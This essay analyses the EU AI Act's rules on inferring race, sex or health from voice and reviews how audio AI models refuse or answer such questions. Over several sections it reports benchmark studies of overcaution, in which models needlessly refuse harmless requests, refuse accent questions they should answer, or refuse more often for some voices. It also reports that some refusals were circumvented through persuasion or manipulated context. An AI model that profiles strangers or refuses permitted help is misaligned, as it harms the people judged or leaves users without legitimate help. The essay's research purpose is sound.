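| Accent-adapting recogniser | No | Probably not | Perhaps | Interpretation |
| Call centre flagging depression | For staff, yes | For customers, yes | For customers, yes | Rests on guidelines |
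| Labels for a bias audit | No, for a stored dataset | Perhaps | Probably not for volunteers | Exception settled, its limits unclear |
| General assistant asked to guess ethnicity | Depends on use | Depends on documentation and use | Depends on use | Mostly interpretation |

The simplest case is the race classifier, software that labels callers "Black", "white" or "Asian" from the sound of their voices. A company that sells it meets all five conditions, and so does a client that uses it, even if the client only wants statistics, because the software has to categorise each caller to produce them.

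A music service that chooses adverts by apparent gender doesn't break the ban, because sex isn't one of the attributes the ban covers. Under the draft guidelines, it isn't high-risk. It does have to tell listeners that it is categorising them. The exception for ancillary functions doesn't apply, because a service can show adverts without guessing anyone's sex. It also needs a legal ground under the GDPR.

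This answer can depend on what is being advertised. Using the system to target job adverts would make it high-risk under the employment section. A company that picked out people with older voices to sell them fraudulent investments could break a different ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age. The Bundesnetzagentur gives scams aimed at older people as an example of that practice.

A speech recogniser that adapts to accents does biometric categorisation if it assigns speakers to categories. A system that labels the clinic's caller "Polish accent" and sends her to a specialised model does this, but a single model trained on many accents doesn't. The labelling system probably still isn't high-risk, because an accent is a feature of speech, much as skin colour is a feature of the body, and the system doesn't need to infer her ethnic origin from it.

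The second design might escape the notice duty under the exception for ancillary functions. The accent label is useless without the transcription service, but it is strictly necessary only if a single recogniser can't transcribe the different accents well enough. Necessity is harder to show now that some recent recognisers handle many accents about equally well. If the company also stored the label and used it for marketing, it would lose the exception for that use.

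Whether the Act bans a call centre from using voice AI to flag depression depends on whose voice it analyses. Article 5(1)(f) bans systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the European Commission, detecting depression or burnout in employees doesn't qualify for this exception. The ban also covers people applying for jobs.

Customers don't have this protection, but a system that flags them for depression is almost certainly high-risk. It isn't obvious which entry applies. Depression is a health condition, which suggests point 1(b), but a system may detect it by inferring sadness, which suggests point 1(c) on emotion recognition. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission says that identifying whether someone is sick isn't emotion recognition, yet it also lists detecting depression among the medical uses of emotion recognition. Both entries impose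 the same duties from December 2027, and customers must already get a notice.

The call centre also has to keep its staff out of the analysis, because every call contains an employee's voice as well as a customer's. The Commission expects safeguards to avoid screening workers when a system aimed at other people may pick them up too.

A bias audit is safest when volunteers state their own race, because no system has to infer it. If an auditor uses software to label the race of speakers in a lawfully acquired set of recordings, the dataset exception covers the labelling. The software might still be high-risk, because the Commission expects most systems that fall under an exception from a ban to be classified that way.

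The exception is much less likely to cover auditing software that guesses each live caller's race and then deletes the guess. The software still categorises each caller individually, and a stream of live calls isn't obviously a dataset. Lawfully recording the calls and labelling them afterwards would fit the exception's wording better. But if the company then copied the labels into customers' files, it would no longer be just labelling a dataset.

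### Does a general assistant exist for this purpose?

The general assistant is the hardest case. If someone plays it a recording and asks, "What ethnicity is this person?", and it names one, it has assigned a person to a category based on their voice. But the Act defines a biometric categorisation system as one "for the purpose of" doing this, and most people use assistants for other things.

The strongest argument against classing a voice model as a biometric categorisation system is that it may be able to infer protected attributes without being intended to. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider says in its instructions, marketing and technical documentation. If capability were enough, almost every audio language model would count, because a simple classifier can often work out speakers' sex from a model's internal vectors. Even a speech recogniser such as Whisper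 might count. The Commission also describes the ban as covering systems that "have as their objective" to infer the listed attributes.

The European Commission applies the bans to general-purpose systems too. It says providers shouldn't market systems that are "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a banned way. In a footnote on the emotion ban, it even suggests that a system's ability to infer emotions can be enough to trigger the ban when a company puts the system on the market.

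The footnote only weakly supports a capability test. It concerns a ban with different wording, and elsewhere in the same guidelines the Commission accepts that a company may sell a general-purpose system that can infer emotions if it excludes banned uses. An assistant's ability to guess ethnicity probably doesn't by itself make it a biometric categorisation system.

A user can still supply the missing purpose. A recruiter who uploads interview recordings and asks for each candidate's race is using the assistant to categorise people. The Commission reads "use" to include any misuse that amounts to a banned practice, whether or not the provider could have foreseen it. So the recruiter would probably break the ban, and couldn't blame the provider for not forbidding this use.

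If the recruiter asked for ethnic origin instead, the high-risk rules would probably apply. Someone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Someone who asks the same question about a podcast host out of curiosity has no duties under the Act, because that is personal use. The company behind the assistant keeps its own duties in all these cases.

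Those duties are fairly loose. The Commission expects providers to take "effective and verifiable measures" against foreseeable misuse, where feasible and proportionate. For bans that depend on a specific purpose, including this one, it accepts that a provider may have to rely mainly on instructions and terms of use. A provider that learns a particular customer is using its system for a banned purpose should act.

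According to Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), the draft guidelines could make general-purpose systems high-risk unless their documentation consistently excludes high-risk uses. The law firm calls this "a very significant expansion". A provider that doesn't want its assistant to count as an ethnic classifier should therefore exclude that use in its instructions, and shouldn't advertise that the assistant can guess where people are from.

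Providers have good reason to do more than prohibit inferring race in their terms of use. A company selling an emotion recognition system may not know whether a customer has a lawful medical use for it, but inferring race from a voice has far fewer lawful uses, mainly labelling datasets and private curiosity. Blocking such requests would therefore do little harm to legitimate users. The Commission leaves the choice of safeguards open, and training the assistant to decline is an obvious option.

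But an assistant that refuses to name anyone's race might still give worse advice to people who sound Black, without ever assigning them to a category. The ban probably doesn't cover this, because the definition requires a system whose purpose is to assign people to categories. The Future of Privacy Forum raises a similar doubt about systems that avoid explicit inferences but produce much the same outcomes. Someone who got the worse advice would have to rely on equality law instead.

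## How models are trained to decline, and how well it works

A provider that wants its assistant to decline when someone asks for a caller's race can train it to do so. Refusal training usually takes five steps:

1. Write a policy on which questions about a speaker the model should answer.
2. Collect requests, each with a recording.
3. Supply the answer the model should give to each request.
4. Train the model to produce those answers.
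5. Test it on new requests, counting both wrongful answers and needless refusals.

To train a model to decline, a developer might pair a clinic caller's recording with the question "How intelligent is she?" and the answer "I can't judge that from a voice." The developer would also pair the recording with "What day does she want?" and the answer "Thursday", because a model trained only on refusals may learn to decline every question about a speaker.

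The requests used to train models to decline come from several sources. Before releasing GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI had more than 100 outside testers look for ways to make it misbehave, and it sometimes used their findings to generate more training examples. Microsoft used a speech generator to convert its existing text safety data into audio for its Phi-4 multimodal model, according to the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025). Such data probably contain few questions about how a speaker sounds, since people wrote them for text-only models.

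In the simplest form of training, software measures how unlikely the model finds the supplied answer:

loss = −[log P(*y*₁ | *Z*) + log P(*y*₂ | *Z*, *y*₁) + …],

where *Z* is the recording together with the question, and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the successive words or word fragments of the answer. If the model gives the first word a probability of 2%, that word adds 3.9 to the loss (using natural logarithms). At 90% it would add only 0.1. The software adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the loss and repeats this over many examples, until answers like the supplied ones become likely. Developers often also have people or other models rate competing answers, then train the model towards the ones with higher ratings.

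OpenAI's rule on speaker identification shows why the last step needs two kinds of test, one for requests the model should refuse and one for requests it should answer. GPT-4o should refuse to say which celebrity is speaking an ordinary sentence, but if someone recites "four score and seven years ago", it should still name Abraham Lincoln as the source. The released model correctly refused 98% of the first kind of request, up from 83% in an early version, and correctly answered 83% of the second kind, up from 70%.

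Needless refusals can be far more common than that. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests audio models on harmless requests that seem dangerous. In a neutral voice, a Gemini 2.5 model refused 65.8% of them and Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8%. Qwen3-Omni's rate fell to 41.8% when a female voice replaced a male one speaking the same words. The benchmark's requests were chosen because they were likely to be refused, so these rates don't describe everyday use, but they suggest that developers should test refusals in many voices.

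Counting refusals takes some judgement. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) counted them both by searching replies for typical refusal phrases and by asking another language model whether each reply was a refusal. A reply such as "It's hard to tell, but perhaps a teacher" could count as a refusal under one method and an answer under the other.

### OpenAI's two categories

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o contains the first documented policy on what a general voice model should say about speakers. The policy divides questions by whether the audio could support an answer.

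| Category | What it covers | OpenAI's examples | Trained response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded inference | Conclusions that the audio alone couldn't settle | Race, socioeconomic status or occupation, religious beliefs, personality, political attributes, intelligence, appearance, gender identity, sexual preference, criminal history | Refuse |
| Sensitive trait attribution | Conclusions that the audio could plausibly support | Accent, nationality | Answer with a hedge |

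OpenAI's example of a hedged answer is "Based on the audio, they sound like they have a British accent." The wording makes clear that the conclusion comes from the audio and could be wrong. But the model is still stating an inference, and the hedge would be lost if a company saved "British accent" in a customer's file.

This is a sensible way to divide the questions, because it discourages the guesses with the least evidence. But nationality is in the wrong category, since you can't determine it from an accent. The examples also leave out sex, age and health. They include gender identity, but it's unclear whether "Is this a man or a woman?" is a question about identity or about the sound of a voice.

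OpenAI reports that correct behaviour on these questions rose from 60% in an early version of GPT-4o to 84% in the released one. Correct behaviour means refusing ungrounded inferences and giving safe, hedged answers about sensitive traits. The result combines two quite different skills:

accuracy = *u* × *r* + (1 − *u*) × *h*,

where *u* is the share of test questions that call for a refusal, *r* is how often the model refuses those, and *h* is how often it properly answers the rest. Suppose that half of the questions call for a refusal. A model that refuses 98% of those and properly answers 70% of the others scores 84%. So does one that refuses only 70% of the time when it should and answers properly 98% of the time. The first model is overcautious and the second tells many users what it thinks of a stranger's religion or intelligence.

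OpenAI also doesn't say what share of the questions called for a refusal. If it was 84%, a model that refused everything would get the same score as GPT-4o. The company published separate figures for speaker identification in the same document, so it could presumably have done so here. Readers also can't tell from a single score whether the model was better at declining questions about race than about occupation, or whether it named accents correctly.

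He and colleagues later found that GPT-4o's refusals did not always hold.

### Refusal rates by attribute

The table shows how often models refused to infer each attribute in Wang and colleagues' tests on HearSay, the benchmark whose accuracy results appear earlier. The last column averages the nine open models.

| Attribute | GPT-4o-Audio | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Open models, average |
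|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 100% | 0.8% | 43.8% | 11.5% |
| Income | 94.2% | 46.3% | 61.1% | 20.1% |
| Education | 65.0% | 29.2% | 20.7% | 5.3% |
| Gender | 63.4% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Accent | 54.4% | 0.6% | 16.0% | 0.1% |
| Social class | 49.3% | 5.1% | 16.3% | 4.9% |
| Age | 25.9% | 0.0% | 8.1% | 0.8% |
| Health | 20.2% | 1.2% | 13.2% | 10.2% |

GPT-4o-Audio refused much more than the others, but it didn't follow OpenAI's policy very closely. It refused more than half of the questions about accent, which it was supposed to answer. It refused fewer than half of those about social class, although OpenAI lists socioeconomic status as something it shouldn't infer. Income is part of socioeconomic status too, and there it refused almost every time. (The appendix calls the model GPT-4o-mini-audio, so this may have been a smaller version than the one in OpenAI's own tests.)

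Most of the open models almost never refused, and a few exceptions account for much of the average refusal rate. MiniCPM-o-2.6 refused 85.4% of questions about health, while the other eight open models averaged 0.8%. It also refused 95.5% of questions about income, and Qwen-Omni-Turbo refused 64.5%. No other open model refused more than 11% of the income questions.

An ordinary user would not ask these questions, and the researchers told each model that it was a "Forensic Vocal Profiler". That role may have made some models more likely to answer and others more likely to refuse. The judge also counted "I cannot determine" as a refusal, so the refusal rates include cases where a model couldn't tell as well as cases where it declined to answer.

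In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models about five of the attributes tested in HearSay, using HearSay's recordings but a different judge. GPT-4o-Audio again refused nearly all questions about income (98%) and weight (92%). But it refused only 21% on education, compared with 65% in HearSay, and 17% on social class, compared with 49%. The prompts, the choice of clips and the version of the model could all have contributed to these differences. Refusal rates near 100% seem to stay high when the test changes, but a rate of around 50% may depend as much on the test as on the model.

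### Telling a model not to guess

A company that uses someone else's model usually can't retrain it, but it can write a system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's question. Wang and colleagues tried system prompts on six open models.

| Attribute | Average refusals, original prompt | Average refusals, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 27.8% | 99.9% |
| Education | 5.2% | 58.0% |
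| Social class | 7.2% | 55.2% |
| Health | 15.0% | 43.7% |
| Weight | 17.1% | 37.7% |
| Age | 1.2% | 31.6% |
| Accent | 0.1% | 14.5% |
| Gender | 0.9% | 0.9% |

On average, the instruction stopped almost all guesses about income and had no effect on guesses about gender, but results varied widely between models. Kimi-Audio went from refusing 0.5% of questions about age to refusing 98%. MERaLION began refusing nearly every question about income but still answered every question about health, social class and weight.

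Wang and colleagues describe the privacy prompt as telling models to refrain from inferring personal attributes, but the version in their appendix only tells them to avoid "speculative inferences" about sensitive attributes "unless they are crucial for the task". Inferring "female" from a voice that is plainly a woman's is hardly speculative, and if the user asks for the speaker's gender, inferring it is crucial for the task. The result for gender therefore shows only that this prompt failed, and a stricter one might work.

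Another problem with the comparison is that the privacy prompt also changed the model's role from profiler to "a helpful AI assistant", which may explain some of the extra refusals. A fairer test would have added only the privacy instruction.

Microsoft got a much better result with its own system prompt. In its tests, Phi-4 inferred sensitive attributes from the user's voice on 27% of prompts, compared with 49% for Qwen2-Audio. Adding a system prompt cut Phi-4's rate to 0.4%. GPT-4o made such inferences 2% of the time with a Microsoft prompt written to prevent them. So a system prompt can work very well, at least on a developer's own test questions. Microsoft also found that Phi-4 was more likely to give undesirable answers when users manipulated the context or tried to persuade it.

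Even without special instructions, Phi-4 made an inference on only 27% of Microsoft's prompts. That is hard to reconcile with HearSay, where it refused just 0.4% of questions about gender, 3.1% about income and 16.7% about education, its highest refusal rate. Every HearSay prompt was written to push for an answer, while many of Microsoft's may not have been. Anyone choosing a model for a clinic should probably run both kinds of test, since most callers won't ask the assistant to profile anyone, but a curious employee might.

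### Why refusals are so uneven

Developers don't publish their training examples, so any explanation of these patterns is partly guesswork. Models may have learned to refuse particular topics. A written question about a stranger's income sounds intrusive, and a text model may have learned to decline it long before it was given audio input. By contrast, "Is the speaker male or female?" sounds like a routine question about a recording.

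Two studies of refusals in general fit this idea. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found that refusal rates varied widely by type of harmful request, and were higher for drug abuse, financial crime and privacy violations. The researchers suggest that safety training may give some categories more weight. *VoxSafeBench* found a similar pattern in fairness tests. In text, Gemini 3 Pro avoided an unjustified preference 97% of the time when a question linked a group to crime, but only 56% of the time when it had to say who suited a job. The researchers think developers write explicit rules about race and crime, while a question about jobs looks like a request for ordinary advice.

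*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) measured how altering single directions in a model's internal vectors affected its tendency to start a reply with a refusal. The effect was strongest in the middle and later layers of the text model that the audio model was built on, and close to zero in the connector between that text model and the audio encoder. If refusals depend mostly on parts built for text, they may respond mainly to how a question is worded, but this is an extrapolation. The researchers warn that their result doesn't show where a model computes whether to refuse, or imply that the audio is irrelevant.

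*VoxSafeBench* found similar behaviour. GPT-4o-Audio refused about 97% of spoken English requests that were harmful in themselves, but it usually complied when the words were harmless and only the sound revealed a problem. When asked directly, it detected other people talking in the background in 57.5% of cases, but it took account of them in only 8.3% of cases when a user raised a private matter.

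A simpler explanation, which probably accounts for part of the gap, is that models sometimes decline because they can't infer the attribute. Most models can identify a speaker's gender from voice but not their income, so they will say "I cannot determine" much more often about income, and HearSay counts that as a refusal. This can't explain the whole gap, because most open models were no better than chance on health and hardly ever declined to answer.

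It also doesn't explain why GPT-4o-Audio refused so many questions about accent. Perhaps the model learned to refuse questions that only resemble the ones it was trained to decline. "What accent does she have?" is similar to "What religion is she?" because both ask for a judgement about a stranger, so a model trained on many refusals of the religion question may start refusing the accent question too. If so, the remedy would be more training examples with good hedged answers about accents.

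If refusals do depend mainly on wording, some reasonable policies will be hard to teach. A developer might want its assistant to tell an English learner how strong her own accent is but decline the same question about her husband in the background. The words could be identical, so the model would have to tell whose voice was whose. *VoxSafeBench* includes a related task, where a model has to tell a secret to the person who shared it and keep it from anyone else. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 77% right in English. Most of the open models scored around 50%, the same as guessing.

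### What developers say now

Most of what is known about OpenAI's refusals concerns GPT-4o, which no longer provides ChatGPT's default voice. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), published in July, covers the models that now do. OpenAI had testers try, among other things, to get these models to identify sensitive traits, and it says follow-up rounds confirmed that its safeguards were robust. But the card gives no refusal rate for such requests. Its results tables cover sexual content, illegal behaviour, mental health, personal data, emotional reliance, self-harm, hate and gore. The card also doesn't repeat the 2024 policy, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT is still meant to refuse to guess someone's religion and to hedge about their accent.

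OpenAI may have become stricter about at least one attribute, age. In the age-check study described earlier, gpt-audio refused every question about whether a speaker was over 13, whereas GPT-4o Audio Preview had answered some.

Companies that build their own voice products on OpenAI's models get even less information. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) announced GPT-Realtime-2 in May. Its safety section mentions classifiers that can halt harmful conversations and safeguards that developers can add themselves, but it does not mention inferring speakers' attributes. A clinic using that model would be wise to write its own instructions and test them for each attribute.

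OpenAI is much clearer about what users may do. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit classifying people by their personal traits or biometric data, including "inferring sensitive attributes". Its *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* also lists the Act's ban on inferring race, beliefs or sexual orientation from biometric data. A recruiter who uploads interviews and asks for each candidate's race breaks these rules whether or not the model answers. However, the rules apply to the recruiter and don't specify how the model will respond.

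The same usage policies prohibit "unsolicited safety testing". When He and colleagues tested GPT-4o in 2025, they noted that OpenAI had a safe harbour for good-faith safety research. If the new wording narrows that protection, it could discourage the outside tests that have produced nearly all the detailed figures on refusals.

Microsoft is unusually explicit for a developer of open-weight models. Its technical report says that Phi-4 should ideally not infer sensitive attributes from a user's voice at all. In the model card, *Phi-4-multimodal-instruct*, the company warns that the model may sometimes try to infer personality, country of origin, gender or similar traits when asked, and says that the model isn't intended for biometric categorisation. Microsoft's position is stricter than OpenAI's 2024 policy, which allowed hedged answers about nationality. Such a statement could also help keep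 a general-purpose model out of the EU's high-risk category. But Microsoft's best result, the 0.4%, depends on a system prompt that anyone who downloads the model can leave out.

The rest of the industry is harder to compare. He et al. (2025) observed that many open-source projects didn't test for these risks, and that commercial developers often did but kept their tests private. Terms of use don't offer a common standard either. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI and found that their restrictions varied substantially in strictness and detail.

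In *VoxSafeBench*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused 4.3% of questions about speakers' education, health, income, social class and weight. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni refused 0.3%, although it had refused half of the harmless requests in *AOR-Bench*. Gemini 3 Pro refused only 3% of the questions about income, compared with 46% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in *HearSay*. The difference between the tests could explain the drop, but GPT-4o-Audio and Kimi-Audio, the two models tested on both, refused questions about income more often in *VoxSafeBench* than in *HearSay*. So Google's newer model probably does guess speakers' incomes more readily than its older one.

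## Arguments for and against training models to decline

If Google's newer model guesses speakers' incomes more readily, that is a step backwards only if models ought to decline such questions. The case for declining has four premises:

1. Many inferences from a voice are unreliable.
2. A fluent answer gives a weak inference more authority than it deserves.
3. The person judged is often not the person asking.
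4. A general-purpose model can't see what people will do with its answer.

On this view, a general model should decline by default when someone asks it to infer a protected attribute. Suppose a letting agent plays an assistant a voicemail from someone who wants to view a flat and asks, "What's her background?" The assistant's answer may well be wrong, but it will sound expert. The caller never agreed to the inference, and the assistant can't know whether the agent is curious or is deciding whom to call back.

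### How well the premises hold up

Unreliability is a good reason not to guess the caller's religion or income, but it doesn't justify declining to say that she sounds like a woman, since most audio models get that right. It also favours answering "A voice doesn't show that", which is true and useful, over a refusal such as "I can't help with that", which may leave the agent thinking that the assistant is withholding the answer. But models are bad at recognising when their guesses are unreliable. Three of them, for example, called nearly every accent "Mainstream US English". Until models can estimate their own accuracy, developers have to decide which attributes the models should decline to infer.

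A hedge such as "it sounds as if" could make people less likely to trust a fluent answer too much. But some models also give reasons that make a bad guess more convincing, as Gemini did when it described mature adult voices in garbled recordings of children. Direct evidence that people trust a chatbot's judgement of a voice over their own ears is hard to find. The letting agent, for example, can hear a strong accent in the voicemail without a model's help. The apparent authority of an answer probably matters most for attributes that people can't hear for themselves, such as income or illness, which models are also worst at inferring.

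The premise about third parties is true of the letting agent but not of a learner asking about her own accent, so it supports a narrower rule than "always decline". It also isn't wrong in itself to talk about other people's voices, as friends often do.

The point about unseen uses proves too much if it stands alone. A model doesn't know what people will do with a street map, and nobody thinks it should refuse to give directions. What matters is the balance of harm and benefit. Let *p* be the share of askers who would use the answer against the person judged, *H* the harm each would do, *c* the fraction of that harm a refusal would prevent, and *B* the benefit of an answer to everyone else. Refusing is better when

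*p* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*.

If the harm is 50 times the benefit, and refusal prevents only a fifth of it because the other askers who mean harm find out some other way, then refusing is better when *p*, the share of askers who mean harm, is above about 9%. If the answer helps almost nobody, as with a guess at someone's religion, refusing is better even when *p* is very small. Nobody seems to have published figures for *p*, so much of the disagreement about refusal is about numbers that people are guessing.

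Telling a model about the intended use doesn't reliably make it decline when it should. He et al. gave GPT-4o instructions that ruled out emotion recognition at work. They played it 174 clips of actors speaking neutral sentences happily or angrily, presented as coming from a legal workplace. GPT-4o refused to name the emotion for only 43.1% of the clips, but it always refused when it received transcripts instead.

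### What refusal costs and what it doesn't touch

The clearest argument against training models to decline is that they would withhold harmless help. A language learner wouldn't get an honest answer about her accent. A deaf person following a meeting through captions may want to know who has started speaking. Everyone else in the room can hear that the speaker is an older man with a Scottish accent. If the assistant won't say so, only the deaf person misses this information, which nobody else treats as private. The assistant could describe only the sound ("a low, slightly hoarse voice"), but most hearing people wouldn't remember him that way.

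A similar problem has come up with image models. A paper by He and colleagues cites a report from Be My Eyes, a service for blind people, that faces in images were blurred before GPT-4V received them. Blurring protects strangers, but it presumably also keeps blind users from learning what a sighted person would see.

Models can also needlessly refuse some groups of speakers more often than others. In *AOR-Bench*, MiMo-V2-Omni, like Qwen3-Omni, refused male voices more often than female voices (48.1% against 41.7%).

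Another objection is that anyone determined to infer an attribute can use a specialised classifier. This is true for sex. *Reference-free Adversarial Sex Obfuscation in Speech* (Qu, Panariello and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier that anyone can download, and its error rate on ordinary recordings was about 7%. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (Ur Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia, 2026) trained a small classifier on top of a public speaker-recognition model and got 99% accuracy from single recordings of celebrities. Many open audio models also answer when asked to infer an attribute.

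But most letting agents won't install a classifier out of passing curiosity, and for sexual orientation or religion, a good one may not exist. Other tools lower *c*, the share of harm that refusal prevents, but not to zero.

The last objection is that a model that declines to answer can still silently use a caller's voice. That is true, but it doesn't entitle the letting agent to an answer. It might if refusal kept auditors from learning what a model had picked up, but they can learn this better by comparing its replies to different voices than by asking it.

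The loss of harmless help is the only objection strong enough to show that a model should answer, in the learner's case and probably in the deaf user's. Refusal can achieve less because classifiers exist. It also doesn't prevent silent use, so developers need other measures as well. None of these objections is strong for guesses about religion, sexual orientation or income, because guesses little better than chance help hardly anyone.

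### Testing OpenAI's line

In its 2024 policy, OpenAI drew the line by evidence, with race on the refused side and accent on the answered side.

Listeners often recognise ethnic dialects, sometimes from just the word "hello", and a critic could cite this as a reason not to train models to decline. But those listeners are recognising a way of speaking, which is why John Baugh could pass for a member of three different groups. A recording can support the claim that a woman speaks African American English, but not that she is Black, so OpenAI was right to refuse questions about race and should have treated nationality the same way.

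Accent is the harder case, because it can stand in for national origin. If the assistant tells the letting agent that the caller "sounds Polish", he can reject her as easily as if it had said she was Polish. OpenAI lists surveillance and unequal quality of service among the possible harms of inferring accent or nationality.

The agent could also get around the refusal on race by asking, "Is that African American English?" A developer could block questions about that dialect, but this would treat an ordinary way of speaking as unmentionable. A Black user asking about her own speech would get a refusal where a Scottish user would get an answer.

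Another weakness of using reliability to decide which questions a model should answer is that models would answer more of them as they improve, just when accurate inferences make discrimination easier. The table shows how answers about a stranger's voice would differ under each approach.

| Question | OpenAI's 2024 policy | If only reliability counted | If only harm counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| How intelligent is she? | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
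| What race is she? | Refuse | Refuse for now | Refuse |
| What is her nationality? | Hedged answer | Refuse | Refuse |
| What accent does she have? | Hedged answer | Hedged answer | Depends on the use |
| Is this a woman's voice? | Unclear | Answer | Depends on the use |

A model should decide whether to answer based on the potential harm, and how confidently to answer based on how reliable the inference is. But a list of attributes can't capture harm, because harm depends on who is asking and why.

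### Alternatives to a list of forbidden attributes

A list does have advantages, since developers can train a model on it, outsiders can test it, and users can understand it. But attributes that seem harmless alone can identify someone in combination. Ur Rahman and colleagues inferred sex, age group, accent and profession for 72 celebrities from many recordings of each, and 31.9% of them had a combination no one else in the group shared. The share would be smaller in a larger group, but a model that answers one question at a time won't detect that its answers add up to a profile.

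Four other approaches could replace such a list or work alongside it.

| Approach | Agent asks about a caller | Learner asks about her accent | Deaf user wants a speaker described | Effect on silent use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse listed attributes | Declines | Declines if accent is listed | Declines if listed | None |
| Discuss only the user's own voice | Declines | Answers | Declines | None |
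| Permit vetted uses | Declines | Answers in an approved tutor | Answers in an approved captioning app | None |
| Train for equal answers across voices | No change | No change | No change | Reduces it |
| Remove the attribute from the audio | Can't answer | Can't answer | Can't answer | Reduces it |

Discussing only the user's own voice fits the privacy argument best, because the person judged has asked for the judgement. But it is again difficult to know whose voice is whose. Using SH-Bench, a benchmark of selective hearing, Luo and colleagues found that models with strong audio comprehension don't necessarily protect bystanders. Answering only about live speech, and never about uploaded files, would partly solve the problem of telling voices apart. The letting agent could still play a recording to his phone through a loudspeaker, but few people would do that by accident.

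Allowing vetted uses would help both the deaf user and the learner. A provider can check what a captioning company does and hold it to a contract, which a model can't do in conversation. GPT-4o didn't follow its instructions about emotions at work, so the provider should probably enforce the permission outside the model, by offering approved customers a separate version. But vetting would favour established companies over a deaf person who wants to use an ordinary assistant.

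Training a model to give equal answers directly addresses its silent use of attributes it infers from a voice. A developer plays the model the same request in many voices and rewards it for giving equally good replies. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-4o. The developer has to choose which vocal differences the model should ignore, because a sobbing caller needs a different reply from a calm one. This training doesn't address direct questions about a speaker's attributes, so it can supplement refusal but not replace it.

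### Removing the attribute before the model receives it

A model cannot state or use an attribute it never receives. Transcription removes the sound altogether, and researchers have tried for years to remove only the private information while keeping most of the sound.

An early attempt shows why this is hard. Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, imagined a phone that converts speech into vectors and sends only those to a remote speech recogniser. They wanted the vectors to carry the words but hide who was speaking. So they added an adversary, a second network that tried to work out from the vectors which of 251 people had spoken. The adversary learned to guess better while the encoder learned to minimise

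*L*(words) − α × *L*(speaker),

where *L*(words) measures the recogniser's errors, *L*(speaker) measures the adversary's errors, and α sets how much hiding the speaker matters. The minus sign rewards the encoder when the adversary fails. In practice, a "gradient reversal layer" flips the sign of the adversary's learning signal on its way back to the encoder.

With α at 2, the adversary's accuracy at identifying the 251 speakers used in adversarial training fell from 46.3% to 2.5%, while the recogniser's word error rate rose from 10.9% to 12.5%. The protection didn't carry over when the researchers used a different recognition system to tell apart speakers who hadn't taken part in that training. This system's equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where false matches and missed matches are equally common (50% is guessing), fell from 23.1% to 19.6%, so adversarial training had made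 new speakers slightly easier to tell apart.

In *Privacy in Speech Technology*, a tutorial on the field, Bäckström (2025) explains that adversarial training in general gives no formal assurance of privacy. It shows only that the chosen adversary failed, and a better one might succeed. An alternative is to pass speech through an information bottleneck narrow enough to keep only the words. But Bäckström warns that a bottleneck can carry much more information than it appears to, since even one 32-bit number has enough values to give more than four billion speakers a different code.

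Researchers have since applied adversarial training to protected attributes. In *ROMPAR*, Avram, Antonie and colleagues (2026) trained a recogniser on parliamentary speech from Romania and Moldova, with adversaries for age, gender and dialect. At constant strength, the adversaries raised the word error rate from 15.75% to 20.15%. When the researchers weakened them gradually during training, the rate fell to 14.88%, which was better than with no adversaries. Judging by the paper's settings, the adversaries' weight seems to drop only from 0.5 to about 0.34, so the size of the improvement is a bit surprising. Training a recogniser to remove an attribute therefore doesn't have to make it less accurate. But the researchers didn't test whether a new classifier could still recover the speaker's age, gender or dialect, and Srivastava and colleagues' encoder failed that test.

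Another weakness is that standard gradient reversal treats every moment of a recording alike. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) notes that this can fail to remove cues concentrated in a few moments, and describes methods that focus on those moments instead.

### Changing the voice

Voice conversion alters the recording itself. A typical system separates the words and intonation from the speaker's voice, substitutes another voice, and generates new speech. Qu and colleagues built a version that aims only to hide sex. It shifts the speaker's average pitch to a neutral level, adjusts the resonances towards the average of men and women, and is trained to produce speech that a sex classifier cannot label as male or female. The table gives their results for 40 test speakers.

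| Speech | Equal error rate, ordinary sex classifier | Equal error rate, classifier adapted to the disguise | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.2% | – | 1.84% |
| Earlier method for hiding sex | 36.9% | 16.4% | 2.48% |
| General voice anonymiser | 48.6% | 32.2% | 5.90% |
| Qu and colleagues' method | 55.4% | 47.3% | 2.47% |

The rival methods look much weaker once the classifier has trained on disguised speech. Qu and colleagues' method still works well and adds less than one error per 100 words. But the ordinary classifier in the test appears to be the one the method was trained against, so another classifier might do better.

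Accent is harder to hide, because it lies partly in rhythm and pronunciation, which survive a change of voice. In *Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation*, Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues (2026) tested how well a classifier could identify 13 English accents before and after anonymisation. Its accuracy fell from 57% to between 8% and 28%, depending on the anonymisation system, compared with 7.7% for guessing. With the weakest system, the classifier still recognised the accent in 62% of the clips with an accent from England. *PHONOS* (2026) adds a step that neutralises foreign accents in real time.

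These figures probably understate what a determined attacker could recover, because the classifier hadn't been trained on anonymised speech. The same limitation applies to tests by Ur Rahman and colleagues, in which accuracy at identifying sex fell from 99% to between 47% and 80% across four anonymisers.

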